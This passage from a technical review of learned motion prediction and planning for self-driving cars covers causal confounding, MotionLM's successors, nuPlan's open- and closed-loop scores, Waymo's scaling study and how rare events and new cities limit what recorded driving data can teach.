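$$p(\text{waits} \mid \text{car goes}) = 0.95 \qquad \text{but} \qquad p(\text{waits} \mid do(\text{car goes})) = 0.75$$

where $do$ means that something makes the car go regardless of what the pedestrian signals. The wave is a confounder, a hidden factor that affects both the driver's decision and the pedestrian's behaviour. The object tracks in Waymo's dataset describe a person as a moving box, so they would not show it.

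Seff and colleagues acknowledge that such factors prevent their model from learning causal relationships from recordings alone. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) makes the same point about newer models that predict what follows from a chosen action. More recordings of the same kind would not help, since they would only make the 95 per cent estimate more precise. Engineers would need to record the signals that drivers respond to, or vary the car's behaviour independently of those signals, which is hard to do safely around real pedestrians.

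Some planners accept the error. *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic* (2019) assumes that the self-driving car causes every change in another driver's behaviour. It acknowledges that drivers may be braking for someone three cars ahead, but calls the assumption a useful approximation. This may be reasonable for a slow merge in dense traffic, where the car can back out, but it is much riskier if the car relies on a pedestrian to stop.

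Most predictors still make no conditional predictions, according to *INTERACT* (2026). That paper adapts SMART, another predictor that uses motion tokens, by holding the self-driving car's planned path fixed, much as MotionLM does.

### Models after MotionLM

MotionLM took first place in 2023, and researchers have since improved on its design. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of defining the tokens while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. With 169 tokens like MotionLM's, defined in one coordinate system for the whole scene, the average error over eight seconds was 3.20 metres. Defining the tokens relative to each road user's current position and heading reduced the error to 3.13 metres. SMART's method, which takes its tokens from clusters of recorded paths, had an error of 3.53 metres with 2,048 tokens. The improvement over MotionLM's scheme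 is small, and predicting motion token by token still works well.

Waymo has kept that idea too. The models that Baniodeh and colleagues trained encode the scene once for all road users and predict the motion of eight of them together. The self-driving car can be one of the eight, so the same model can also propose a path for it. Waymo's current driving software also uses one large model for both tasks.

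Other systems work without the list of tracked road users. Vanhoucke's Waymo slides, *Foundation models For autonomous driving*, present MotionLM alongside EMMA, a model based on Google's Gemini. EMMA takes camera images and a text command such as "turn left" and outputs trajectories. NVIDIA's Alpamayo also outputs trajectories, with an explanation. NVIDIA says that Alpamayo has 10 billion adjustable numbers, about a thousand times as many as MotionLM's 9 million, and that its training data include 3 million written chains of reasoning about driving situations.

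Such end-to-end models are trained on different data from MotionLM. Waymo's public end-to-end dataset, from 2025, provides camera images, route instructions and the car's own past and future path, but its listed contents include no tracks of other road users. A model trained on these data could learn to slow down near a pedestrian at the kerb without explicitly predicting the pedestrian's path. Waymo also added a new kind of human data, ratings from human judges, to 479 validation recordings.

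Some developers train a network, which they call a world model, to predict how a whole scene will change. *ReDrive* (2026) prepares a driving model this way, using front-camera video from public datasets. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) combines public recordings with data from Xiaomi's own fleet, which software labels automatically. Video shows details that MotionLM's moving boxes leave out, such as a pedestrian's wave, but a network can learn what a wave means only if the footage contains enough examples.

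## The nuPlan benchmark and whether accurate prediction makes for good driving

MotionLM and most of its competitors earned their rankings in open-loop tests, which compare predictions with recorded motion. Those rankings are of little use for judging safety unless matching the recordings more closely also helps a car drive better. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) tested this for planners in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*. The planners that best matched a human driver's path drove far worse than one built from simple rules. Other researchers have found a similar but weaker mismatch between accuracy and driving performance for motion predictors.

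### Two ways to score a planner

nuPlan, a public benchmark from the self-driving company Motional, contains 1,300 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Its tests are 15-second scenarios from these recordings. A planner receives a route, a goal and the last two seconds of observations, and outputs a path for the next eight seconds.

nuPlan scores planners in both open-loop and closed-loop tests. In the closed-loop tests, the surrounding traffic either replays the recording (the non-reactive test) or includes vehicles that brake for the car ahead of them (the reactive test).

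Dauner and colleagues give the exact scoring rules in their *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023). Both scores have the form

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \prod_{m} s_m \times \frac{\sum_{w} c_w s_w}{\sum_{w} c_w}$$

where each $s_m$ is a check that can reduce the whole score to zero, and each $s_w$ is a measure between 0 and 1 with weight $c_w$.

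The weighted measures in the open-loop score are errors in distance and heading relative to the human driver's path. An average distance error of 2 metres scores 1 − 2/8 = 0.75, and one of 8 metres or more scores zero. The only check is for misses, and a scenario scores zero if more than 30 per cent of its plans miss. A plan misses if, for example, it is more than 16 metres from the human driver's position after eight seconds.

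The closed-loop checks cover collisions that are the car's fault, leaving the road, driving against traffic and making too little progress. The weighted measures are time to collision (weight 5), progress (5), keeping to the speed limit (4) and comfort (2). A car that covers 90 per cent of the human driver's distance and does everything else correctly scores 100 × (5 + 4.5 + 4 + 2)/16 = 97, but it would score 0 if it ran into a pedestrian.

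### A rule-based planner against learned ones

The simplest planner in the comparison is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for following a lane at a reasonable distance from the vehicle ahead. nuPlan also uses it to control the other vehicles in the reactive test. It sets the acceleration to

$$\dot v = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{4}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right]$$

where $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ its desired speed, $s$ the gap to the vehicle ahead, $s^*$ the desired gap and $a$ the maximum acceleration, here 1 metre per second squared. Suppose the car and the vehicle ahead both travel at 10 metres per second. The desired gap is then 16 metres: 1 metre plus 1.5 seconds of travel. With a desired speed of 12.5 metres per second and an actual gap of 32 metres, the car accelerates at 1 − 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.34. If the gap is only 16 metres, the result is 1 − 0.41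 − 1 = −0.41, so the car slows gently.

Dauner and colleagues extended IDM into a planner called PDM-Closed. It assumes every other road user will keep its current velocity. It then generates 15 paths by combining five target speeds with three positions in the lane, simulates each for four seconds, and picks the one that does best on a formula close to nuPlan's closed-loop score. If that path would lead to a collision within two seconds, the car brakes.

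They also trained a small neural network, PDM-Open, to imitate the human drivers. Its only inputs are the centreline of the route and the ego vehicle's motion over the last two seconds. GC-PGP, an earlier network, also receives data about the surrounding road users. PDM-Hybrid uses a network to correct the later part of PDM-Closed's path.

The table gives scores on Val14, a set of 1,118 nuPlan scenarios.

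| Planner | Method | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score (reactive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 92 |
| GC-PGP | Imitation learning | 83 | 55 |
| PDM-Open | Imitation learning | 86 | 54 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules and imitation learning | 84 | 92 |
| Human driver's path, replayed | Recording | 100 | 80 |

PDM-Open had the best open-loop score of these planners, although it receives no information about a pedestrian in front of the car.

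A planner's open-loop score can have little to do with how well it drives. Adding the network to PDM-Closed to make PDM-Hybrid doubled the open-loop score but did not change the closed-loop score, because the network changes only the distant part of each path, and the car receives a new plan before it gets there.

An early version of PDM-Hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan challenge. For the correction, it used a modified GC-PGP that averaged all the paths it generated instead of choosing the most likely one. On its own, the modified network scored slightly higher than the original in the open-loop test (84 against 83) but drove worse (49 against 55). Averaging can lower the error and still give a path that nobody would take, as with the pedestrian at the kerb.

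The replayed human path scores only 80 in the reactive test because the surrounding vehicles no longer behave as they did in the recording, and the replayed car can't respond. PDM-Closed's higher score is therefore not evidence that it drives better than people.

### Why a planner can match the recordings and drive badly

An open-loop test starts every plan from the human driver's recorded position, while a closed-loop test starts each plan wherever the earlier plans have taken the car. A small steering error moves the car off-centre, where human drivers rarely were, so a network trained to imitate them has few examples of how to get back. Its next plan is likely to be worse and to take the car further off-centre, a problem researchers call compounding error.

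A rough calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a planner goes wrong in 1 per cent of half-second steps in familiar situations, and that in a closed-loop test it never recovers from its first mistake. A 15-second scenario has 30 steps. The expected number of wrong steps is 30 × 0.01 = 0.3 in the open-loop test, but in the closed-loop test it is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{30}\left(1-0.99^{t}\right) \approx 4.2$$

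because $1-0.99^{t}$ is the probability of at least one mistake by step $t$. While mistakes remain rare, doubling the length of the drive roughly quadruples this number. Real planners recover from some mistakes, so the example is a worst case. Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, notes that imitation needs artificially disturbed training examples to drive robustly.

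An imitating planner can also score well in open-loop tests by copying the ego vehicle's recent motion. A car's speed changes little from one moment to the next, so continuing that motion predicts most of the human driver's path. A network given only the ego vehicle's past motion, without the centreline, still had an open-loop score of 72. A driver who is braking for a pedestrian was usually braking a moment earlier too, so a network can learn to brake because the car is already braking, without learning to respond to the pedestrian. Such a network then fails to start braking in a closed-loop test. To discourage this shortcut, the learned planner in *CarPLAN* (2026) receives the ego vehicle's current state but not its past motion.

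The third problem is that distance error counts a harmless metre of lag in an empty lane the same as a metre sideways that may put the car into a cyclist. Dauner and colleagues note that the human drivers often exceeded the speed limit. If the human exceeds the limit by 2.5 metres per second, a planner that keeps to it is 20 metres behind after eight seconds, which nuPlan counts as a miss. This probably explains part of the rule-based planners' low open-loop scores.

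PDM-Closed had an advantage in the closed-loop test because it chose its paths with a near copy of the test's scoring formula, but the advantage was probably small. Look built a rule-based planner with its own scoring formula, and that planner scored 90 on the same reactive test.

A more serious objection is that the test is easy. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues argue in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) that lane following with simple collision checks is almost enough to solve Val14. The 2023 results show that imitation could fail at ordinary driving while scoring well on recordings, but they are much weaker evidence of how well rule-based planners handle difficult encounters.

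### Better predictions for the same planner

Those scores measure the quality of the path planned for the ego vehicle. A motion predictor affects driving only through the planner that uses its output. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) reports that in the non-reactive test on Val14, the planner PDM-Closed scored 41 with no predictions, 93 when it assumed other road users would keep a constant velocity, and only 94 when it was given their actual future motion. On interPlan, a set of 80 harder scenarios, the three scores were 16, 43 and 47.

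PDM-Closed clearly needs predictions, but even perfect ones add little on Val14. This may be partly because the planner considers only 15 paths along its own lane, so a prediction that a gap is about to open in the next lane is of little use to it.

*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compared eight predictors in a simulator of crowded streets. It paired each predictor with two planners and rated the driving on safety, speed and smoothness. Driving performance correlated strongly with prediction error measured while the predictor was helping to drive the car, but not significantly with average error on previously recorded traffic.

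Tran and colleagues attribute most of this difference to what they call the dynamics gap. A predictor's output changes what the self-driving car does, which changes what other road users do and therefore what the predictor has to predict next. They estimate that the dynamics gap accounts for 77 per cent of the mismatch with one planner and 70 per cent with the other. For the first planner, scoring the best of several predicted paths instead of a single path also removed 70 per cent of the mismatch, so the effects overlap and their percentages can't be added together. The correlations are also based on only eight predictors.

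Computing time also affected driving scores. With the more sophisticated planner running in real time, a constant-velocity predictor that took 1 millisecond scored 0.753, and LaneGCN, a neural network that took 24 milliseconds, scored 0.637. When the simulator ran thirty times slower, the scores were 0.761 and 0.742, so most of the network's disadvantage came from its slowness.

In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) tested more recent predictors, including Wayformer, in 50 interactive nuPlan scenes with non-reactive traffic. They trained the predictors on four other public datasets. One of their two planners uses only each road user's most probable path. The other, a contingency planner, prepares separate responses to several possible futures and delays choosing between them. "Mini" means a smaller version of the same network.

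| Predictor | minADE on recordings (m) | Driving score, single-path planner | Driving score, contingency planner | Collision rate, contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 0.50 | 65.4 | 83.7 | 6% |
| Wayformer-Mini | 0.53 | 69.3 | 83.6 | 4% |
| MTR | 0.60 | 69.7 | 81.8 | 8% |
| MTR-Mini | 0.64 | 69.7 | 85.0 | 2% |
| AutoBot | 0.60 | 58.5 | 79.0 | 8% |
| AutoBot-Mini | 1.20 | 58.0 | 80.5 | 4% |
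| Simple physics | 2.23 to 3.89 | 69.7 | 74.8 | 4% |
| Actual future | 0 | 74.6 | 88.1 | 2% |

Changing the planner affected scores more than changing the predictor did. The single-path planner with perfect predictions scored no higher than the contingency planner with predictions from simple physics.

Accuracy still helped the contingency planner up to a point. The planner scored better with every neural network than with simple physics, but the most accurate network did not give it the best score. It drove noticeably worse only when the average prediction error during the simulation exceeded about 1.3 metres.

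Bouzidi and colleagues suggest that the single-path planner did badly with AutoBot because the most probable path kept changing, which made the car jerk between plans. Tran and colleagues used different planners and found only a weak link between such instability and driving performance. The effect may depend on how much a planner relies on a single predicted path.

Neither study shows that accuracy is unimportant. In *Measuring What Matters*, Da, Isele and colleagues make the narrower objection that distance errors don't measure how a predictor affects the car's driving. When Tran and colleagues counted only errors in predicting road users who might affect the car's plan, the correlation between accuracy and driving performance improved modestly.

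### Scores since 2023

The best planners now beat PDM-Closed on Val14. Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, compiled these closed-loop scores.

| Planner | Method | Val14, non-reactive | Val14, reactive | interPlan, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.8 | 92.1 | 41.2 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation learning | 89.9 | 82.4 | 24.7 |
| FlowDrive | Imitation learning | 91.2 | 85.4 | 37.0 |
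| GIGAFLOW | Self-play, without human recordings | not reported | 93.8 | not reported |
| FlowDrive* | Imitation learning and rules | 94.8 | 93.0 | 44.1 |
| Mosaic | Chooses between FlowDrive* and PDM-Closed | 95.6 | 94.2 | 54.1 |

Imitation-trained planners have improved a great deal since GC-PGP scored 55 in the reactive test, but the ones in this table without added rules still score below PDM-Closed.

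Planners rank differently on harder tests. Distelzweig and colleagues selected 1,000 highly interactive scenes from Waymo's motion dataset, with IDM controlling the other vehicles. On their own 100-point scale, PDM-Closed scored 24, the imitation-trained model SMART scored 28, and a planner trained by self-play scored 47. In 1,000 randomly chosen scenes, PDM-Closed led again with 64, followed by the self-play planner with 59 and SMART with 48.

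The simulated traffic also affects planners' scores. *nuPlan-R* (2025) describes a version of nuPlan in which a learned model, instead of IDM, controls the surrounding vehicles. Learned planners scored better in this version than in the original.

All of these tests give the planner accurate positions of nearby road users. Look's tests instead used HUGSIM, which renders camera images from reconstructed drives. He kept the perception and prediction software of UniAD, a learned driving system, and replaced only its planner. Nine of 16 rule-based planners outperformed UniAD's own, and the best raised the driving score from 32.0 to 41.8. WA-JEPA, another learned system, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios.

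Open-loop error was still a poor predictor of which planner would drive best. Of the 16 planners in Look, the one closest to the human paths had an average error of 0.735 metres on a different dataset and scored 34.9 on HUGSIM. The one that scored 41.8 had an error of 0.871 metres.

### What comparisons between designs leave open

Most of these studies compare different designs, so they do not rule out that enlarging a given model or training it on more data would make it drive better. GC-PGP and PDM-Closed differ in almost every respect. LaneGCN differs from a constant-velocity formula in computing speed as well as accuracy, and AutoBot differs from MTR in how stable its predictions are. A new design may improve accuracy but also change something else that makes the driving worse. Training the same network on more recordings need not have that side effect.

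Bouzidi and colleagues' smaller networks are a partial exception. MTR-Mini keeps MTR's basic design but has 9.3 million adjustable numbers instead of 65.2 million, and it drove at least as well with both planners. But with the contingency planner, the difference in collisions between the two was only three scenes out of 50, too few to show which is safer. The experiment also varied only the size of the networks, not the training data. To find out whether more human data improves driving, researchers need to hold the design fixed, vary the amount of data and measure the driving itself, as Waymo has since begun to do in simulation.

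## Waymo's scaling study on 500,000 hours of driving

In 2025 Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo tested how a motion predictor's performance changes as it grows and trains on more driving data. They trained 84 versions of one design, closely modelled on MotionLM, and measured how the error fell as they used more computation for training. The versions trained with more computation predicted road users' motion more accurately and drove better in simulation. Waymo concluded that more data and computation can improve its cars on real roads, but the experiment tested driving only in simulation.

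### The recordings and the 84 networks

All the recordings come from Waymo cars driven by human safety drivers. Waymo sampled nearly 6 million drives, removed invalid and near-duplicate material, and kept 59.8 million 30-second segments covering 5.6 million miles. The abstract gives the total as about 500,000 hours, which matches the number and length of the segments, but the table of statistics gives 447,000 hours. Baniodeh and colleagues do not explain the difference. The cars averaged only 11 to 13 miles per hour, depending on which total is used, which suggests mostly slow city driving.

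Each training example is a 16-second window, and a new window starts every 1.5 seconds. A segment yields about nine heavily overlapping examples, so the 541 million examples contain far fewer than 541 million separate pieces of human behaviour.

The networks had between 900,000 and 118 million adjustable numbers, or parameters. Baniodeh and colleagues trained them at seven budgets of compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The largest budget was at most a few hundred times the smallest.

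A larger network needs more arithmetic for each example, so it can train on fewer examples within a fixed computing budget. A network that is too small cannot represent all the patterns in the data, while one that is too large trains on too few examples to learn them. The loss at a given budget therefore forms a U when plotted against network size. Baniodeh and colleagues fitted a curve to each U and took the network size at its lowest point as the best for that budget, a method they borrowed from research on language models.

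### How loss depends on size and data

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how error falls as data, model size or computation grows. Baniodeh and colleagues use the form

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training examples, and $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. The term $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the loss due to the network's limited size, and $B/D^{\beta}$ is the loss due to limited training.

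$E$ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. If the network's inputs are identical for a group of pedestrians and 30 per cent of them step off the kerb, even perfect probabilities give an average loss of −0.3 ln 0.3 − 0.7 ln 0.7 = 0.61. Training cannot reduce this loss, because the inputs do not show which pedestrians will step off.

An invented example shows how the formula guides the use of compute. Suppose $E$ is 1, $\alpha$ is 0.35 and $\beta$ is 0.5, and that limited size adds 0.20 to the current network's loss while limited training adds 0.14. A developer now has ten times as much compute.

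| How the developer spends it | Loss from size | Loss from training | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the increase | 0.20 | 0.14 | 1.34 |
| Ten times the examples | 0.20 | 0.04 | 1.24 |
| Ten times the parameters | 0.09 | 0.14 | 1.23 |
| 3.9 times the parameters, 2.6 times the examples | 0.12 | 0.09 | 1.21 |

Splitting the compute works best because each term shrinks more slowly as it gets smaller. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on deep-learning theory, calls a network "capacity-limited" when a poor split leaves it too small for its data and "data-limited" when a poor split leaves it with too little data for its size.

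If compute is proportional to $N \times D$, minimising the formula gives

$$N_{\text{best}} \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)} \qquad\qquad D_{\text{best}} \propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

where $C$ is the compute. Baniodeh and colleagues do not publish $\alpha$ or $\beta$. They estimated the two growth rates directly from the bottoms of the U-shaped curves:

$$N_{\text{best}} \propto C^{0.63 \pm 0.08} \qquad\qquad D_{\text{best}} \propto C^{0.44 \pm 0.06}$$

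Ten times the compute calls for about 10^0.63 = 4.3 times the parameters (3.5 to 5.1 within the stated uncertainty) and 10^0.44 = 2.8 times the examples (2.4 to 3.2).

The network should grow faster than the data because $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$ in the formula. Doubling the examples shrinks the training term by a larger share than doubling the parameters shrinks the size term, so the network has to grow more to keep the two in balance. This balance varies across driving data. In *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025), which describes a model that predicts driving video, the best amount of data grows as $N^{0.96}$, almost in proportion to network size. Waymo's two exponents imply roughly $N^{0.7}$.

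Waymo's best networks grow quickly with compute, but they are small. The best language model at the same compute has about 50 times as many parameters. A network with a fiftieth of the parameters can process roughly 50 times as much data with the same compute, so driving models benefit more from seeing more examples than from being larger.

Baniodeh and colleagues offer two untested guesses about the reason. Most of the data is uneventful driving, so a training set may have to be huge to include enough of the less common manoeuvres. Driving may also require less stored knowledge than language does. If the first guess is right, choosing recordings more carefully could reduce the amount of data needed.

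Small networks are convenient for a car, which has to predict many times a second. Baniodeh and colleagues had networks draw between 8 and 1,024 possible futures and found that a small network drawing many could match a larger one drawing few. Beyond a certain point, however, the larger network predicted better for the same computation.

### Driving in simulation

Baniodeh and colleagues turned the predictors into planners by giving them a route and briefly training them to output paths for the self-driving car alone. They then ran 30-second simulations of scenarios chosen to be interesting and varied. Some of the other road users repeated their recorded motion, while others were controlled by learned models and could react to the car. Ten times a second, the network sampled 128 possible paths. The software chose a path close to most of the others, with a bonus for progress along the route,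 and the car followed it for a tenth of a second.

A simulation counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or travelled a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. Baniodeh and colleagues adjusted the progress bonus for each network so that all were about equally assertive. The number of failures fell as training compute grew, along a curve similar to the loss curve.

This is better evidence than an open-loop score, but two of the three failure conditions measure how closely the car's progress matches a human's, and Baniodeh and colleagues report only the combined count. If a small network failed 100 scenarios, 10 of them by colliding, and a large network failed 60, again with 10 collisions, failures would fall by 40 per cent while the number of collisions stayed the same. A car could also fail a scenario by waiting longer than the human driver did for a hesitant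 pedestrian.

Baniodeh and colleagues explain the conflict with the nuPlan findings by noting that they changed only the scale of a single design. However, their simulations cannot isolate the value of human data, because network size and the number of training examples rose together. $D$ also counts examples processed in training, which Baniodeh and colleagues say included repeated passes over the data, so a larger $D$ need not mean more recorded driving. According to *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), researchers calibrated the formula on training runs that used each piece of data only once, and repeated data requires different formulas.

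### Studies that varied only the data

In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), Naumann, Gu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained the same network on ten sets of recordings, each twice the size of the one before, from 16 to 8,192 hours. The network received camera images and an instruction such as "turn", and output a single three-second path for the car carrying the cameras. The test recordings came from different places than the training recordings.

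Naumann and colleagues found that open-loop error was still falling with the most training data. The path's final position was off by 0.936 metres after training on 4,096 hours and by 0.912 metres after 8,192. They also tested the car in simulation on two highway routes with little traffic. The distance it drove before leaving the road stopped improving after 256 hours of training data, at about 1 kilometre. They attribute this to the compounding errors that also affect imitation-trained planners on nuPlan.

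Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that their closed-loop success depended on a simple architecture. NVIDIA's network was also simple, so simplicity cannot be the whole explanation. Unlike NVIDIA's network, Waymo's networks received the positions of tracked road users instead of simulated camera images, chose among many sampled paths, and trained on over 50 times as many hours of driving. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters. NVIDIA's simulation was also narrow, mostly testing whether the car could stay in its lane.

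Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), including researchers from the carmaker Li Auto, used over 30,000 hours of driving in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* to train a planner on between 10,000 and 4 million recorded demonstrations. Its open-loop error was proportional to $X^{-0.188}$, where $X$ is the number of demonstrations, so ten times the data reduced the error by 35 per cent. Closed-loop scores did not follow a power law. Navigation and efficiency scores improved steadily, but safety and comfort scores rose quickly at first and then slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations.

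Later papers have described these results too favourably. Baniodeh and colleagues write that Zheng and colleagues found a power law in both open-loop and closed-loop tests. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) likewise states that NVIDIA's study found steady closed-loop gains.

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained imitation-learning planners on up to about 80,000 scenes from Waymo's public dataset. Collisions and other closed-loop errors fell with more data but levelled off after about 20,000 scenes.

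Waymo also examined the networks with linear probes, simple classifiers used here to predict a nearby vehicle's future position from a network's internal numbers. Networks trained on more data were better at ignoring irrelevant vehicles, but they still did not clearly single out those about to come closer. Before a simulated collision, the signal for the area around the car became strong only in the last second, too late to avoid the crash.

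| Study | Largest dataset | What grew | Result in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baniodeh and colleagues | 447,000 hours | Network size and training examples together | Failures kept falling, but along a flattening curve |
| Zheng and colleagues | 30,000 hours | Data | Safety gains slowed after 200,000 to 700,000 demonstrations |
| Naumann and colleagues | 8,192 hours | Data | No gain after 256 hours |
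| Jeon and colleagues | About 80,000 nine-second scenes | Data | Little gain after about 20,000 scenes |

The studies used different simulators and definitions of failure, so the points at which progress slowed are not comparable. But none of the three that varied only the data found that safety kept improving at a steady rate.

### Why the curve flattens

Waymo's own curve bends as well. A plain power law would keep reducing the loss by the same percentage with every tenfold increase in compute. The measurements fitted better when Baniodeh and colleagues added a constant:

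$$L(C) = aC^{b} + L_{\infty}$$

Here $b$ is negative, so the first term shrinks towards zero and the loss approaches $L_{\infty}$. The simulated failures also approach a constant.

The constant may reflect real unpredictability in what people do, in which case no amount of data will remove it. Baniodeh and colleagues think other causes are more likely: too few recordings, too much overlap between examples, and inputs that leave out useful detail. Recording more varied driving would help with the first two. Fixing the third would require adding signals such as a pedestrian's wave to the network's inputs.

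NVIDIA's study gives an idea of what such a constant costs. Naumann and colleagues set the error after 16 hours of data to 1 and fitted

$$y = 0.543 + 1.358\,x^{-0.396}$$

where $x$ is the number of hours. At 8,192 hours the formula gives 0.58. Naumann and colleagues estimate that reducing the error by another 1 per cent would take about 4,000 more hours, 3 per cent about 29,000, and 5 per cent about 273,000. Since $y$ cannot fall below 0.543, even unlimited data would reduce it by less than 7 per cent.

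More data stopped helping much partly because the network was too small to use it. When Naumann and colleagues replaced its image-processing part with a larger one, the new network needed only about 3,000 hours of driving to match the error the old one reached with 8,192 hours.

Wang and colleagues, who compared motion tokens on Waymo's public dataset, reached the opposite limit. Even with artificially varied copies of the data, increasing their predictor from 5.3 to 11.6 million parameters lowered the loss on training scenes from 1.43 to 1.37 but raised it on new scenes from 1.48 to 1.49. The larger network fit its training scenes more closely, but the improvement did not carry over to new ones.

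Extrapolating such curves is risky. Naumann and colleagues fitted a formula to their results up to 2,048 hours, and it predicted that they would need 4,793 hours to match the error they later reached with 8,192. For turns alone, it predicted 2,789 hours. Extrapolation worked better in *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?*, where a video model eight times larger than any used for the fit came within 3.6 per cent of its predicted loss. However, that loss measured the quality of generated video, not safe driving.

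The compute budgets in Waymo's study span little more than a factor of 100, whereas language-model researchers have tested their scaling laws over a factor of about 10 million. Baniodeh and colleagues say that their range is too short to establish a power law for either distance errors or closed-loop failures. In its announcement, *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving*, Waymo more confidently tells developers that they can begin to "know with certainty" that more and better data and larger models will improve performance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes scaling laws as regularities that may break down beyond the tested range, which fits Waymo's evidence better. Outsiders cannot repeat the study because the recordings are private.

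### Events that are too rare to appear

A scaling curve tracks average error, which reveals little about how a model handles rare events. In *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?*, researchers trained a video model on only 55 hours of distinct footage instead of 5,500, repeating each clip nearly 200 times to keep the amount of training the same. The loss rose only from 0.0939 to 0.0980. The model predicted an average clip nearly as well, even though the smaller set must have left out many unusual events that the full set contained. The researchers expect new footage to matter more for larger models that train for longer.

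Even Waymo's much larger collection will lack many of them. If an event happens at random once every $m$ miles, the chance that a dataset of $M$ miles contains no example is about $e^{-M/m}$. For 5.6 million miles this gives:

| How often the event happens | Expected examples | Chance of no example |
|---|---|---|
| Once per 100,000 miles | 56 | Practically zero |
| Once per million miles | 5.6 | 0.4% |
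| Once per 10 million miles | 0.56 | 57% |
| Once per 100 million miles | 0.056 | 95% |

The calculation treats the recordings as ordinary driving. Waymo filtered them for interest and variety, so they may contain somewhat more unusual events than the calculation suggests.

Together, such events matter more than their individual rarity suggests. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of event, each happening on average once in 10 million miles. The dataset would lack about 570 of them. A fleet would meet one of the 1,000 kinds every 10,000 miles, and one of the missing 570 about every 17,500 miles. Waymo would need about 30 million miles of driving to have a 95 per cent chance of recording a particular kind even once, and one example is unlikely to teach a network much.

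A falling loss would not show that a network had learned such an event either. Waymo's data contain about 97 training examples per mile, or nearly a billion per 10 million miles. Waymo's windows overlap, so a single moment falls in the predicted part of about seven of them. If the loss on those seven were higher by 5, the average loss over 10 million miles would rise by less than one ten-millionth. A failure count from simulation also would not show that the network had learned the event if the scenarios do not include it.

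Adding training examples of a known weakness is far more efficient than collecting more data of every kind. Zheng and colleagues chose two kinds of manoeuvre between main roads and side roads that their planner handled badly. They kept the training set at 2 million demonstrations but increased the examples of one manoeuvre from 4,972 to 21,836, which reduced the planner's open-loop error on that manoeuvre by 33 per cent. For the other, an increase from 643 to 2,569 reduced the error by about a quarter. By their general formula, reducing overall error by 33 per cent would take about eight times as much data, or some 15 million more demonstrations.

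This works only if engineers know what is missing and can find recordings of it, so it depends on human foresight, as Uber's hand-written goals did.

A network does not always need an example of the exact event, because it can combine things it learned separately. Zheng and colleagues removed two kinds of situation from the training data, including one in which a car on a highway has to edge around an obstacle. The planner did clearly worse on the missing kinds than on similar ones it had seen when it was trained on 50,000 demonstrations of other situations, but nearly as well when it was trained on 2 million. The training data still included fast driving and edging around obstacles at low speed. It is less clear that a network could work out an unfamiliar human behaviour in the same way, since Zheng and colleagues tested only the self-driving car's own path.

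### Learning from other people's driving

Paying safety drivers to cover hundreds of millions of miles would be slow and expensive, and recordings from driverless cars do not show how a human would have driven those cars. Baniodeh and colleagues therefore tested whether a network can learn to predict the ego vehicle's motion from recordings of other road users.

Baniodeh and colleagues trained networks on the surrounding road users alone, then tested them on the ego vehicle with no further training. The networks predicted its motion reasonably well and improved with compute at a similar rate to networks that had trained on it. To reach the same loss on the ego vehicle, a network needed about 10 miles of data on surrounding road users alone for every 2 to 3 miles of data that also included the safety driver's path.

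If that rate held at larger scale, 100 million observed miles would be as useful as 20 to 30 million demonstrated ones. But all the observations came from Waymo's own cars, with safety drivers at the wheel. The people around each car were on the same streets, in the same traffic and often doing much the same thing as its driver. Baniodeh and colleagues warn about this overlap and suggest repeating the test with recordings from other vehicles. Recordings from a roadside camera, or from a city where Waymo has never driven, might be less useful.

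The exchange rate is also based only on how well a network predicts the human-driven ego vehicle on average. It does not cover predictions of pedestrians and cyclists, whom a driverless car observes just as a human-driven one does. For learning to predict them, a driverless mile may be about as useful as a human-driven one, provided that people behave the same way around driverless cars.

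## Tests of predictors in new cities and on altered scenes

Waymo's scaling study tested its networks on recordings from the same fleet that had supplied their training data. A company that opens in a new city also needs to know how well its predictor works on streets and among people it has never recorded. A 2022 experiment deleted road users from scenes, left everything else unchanged, and tested predictors on the result. A 2024 experiment tested predictors on datasets and cities other than those they were trained on.

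### From one dataset to another

Feng, Bahari and colleagues (2024), in *UniTraj*, converted nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and Waymo's motion dataset to a common format. Every example had two seconds of history, six seconds of future and a map with the same level of detail. They trained three predictors on each dataset and tested them on all three, using only the paths of vehicles. Their score, for which lower is better, is

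$$\lVert \hat y_T^{\,k} - y_T \rVert + (1-p_k)^2$$

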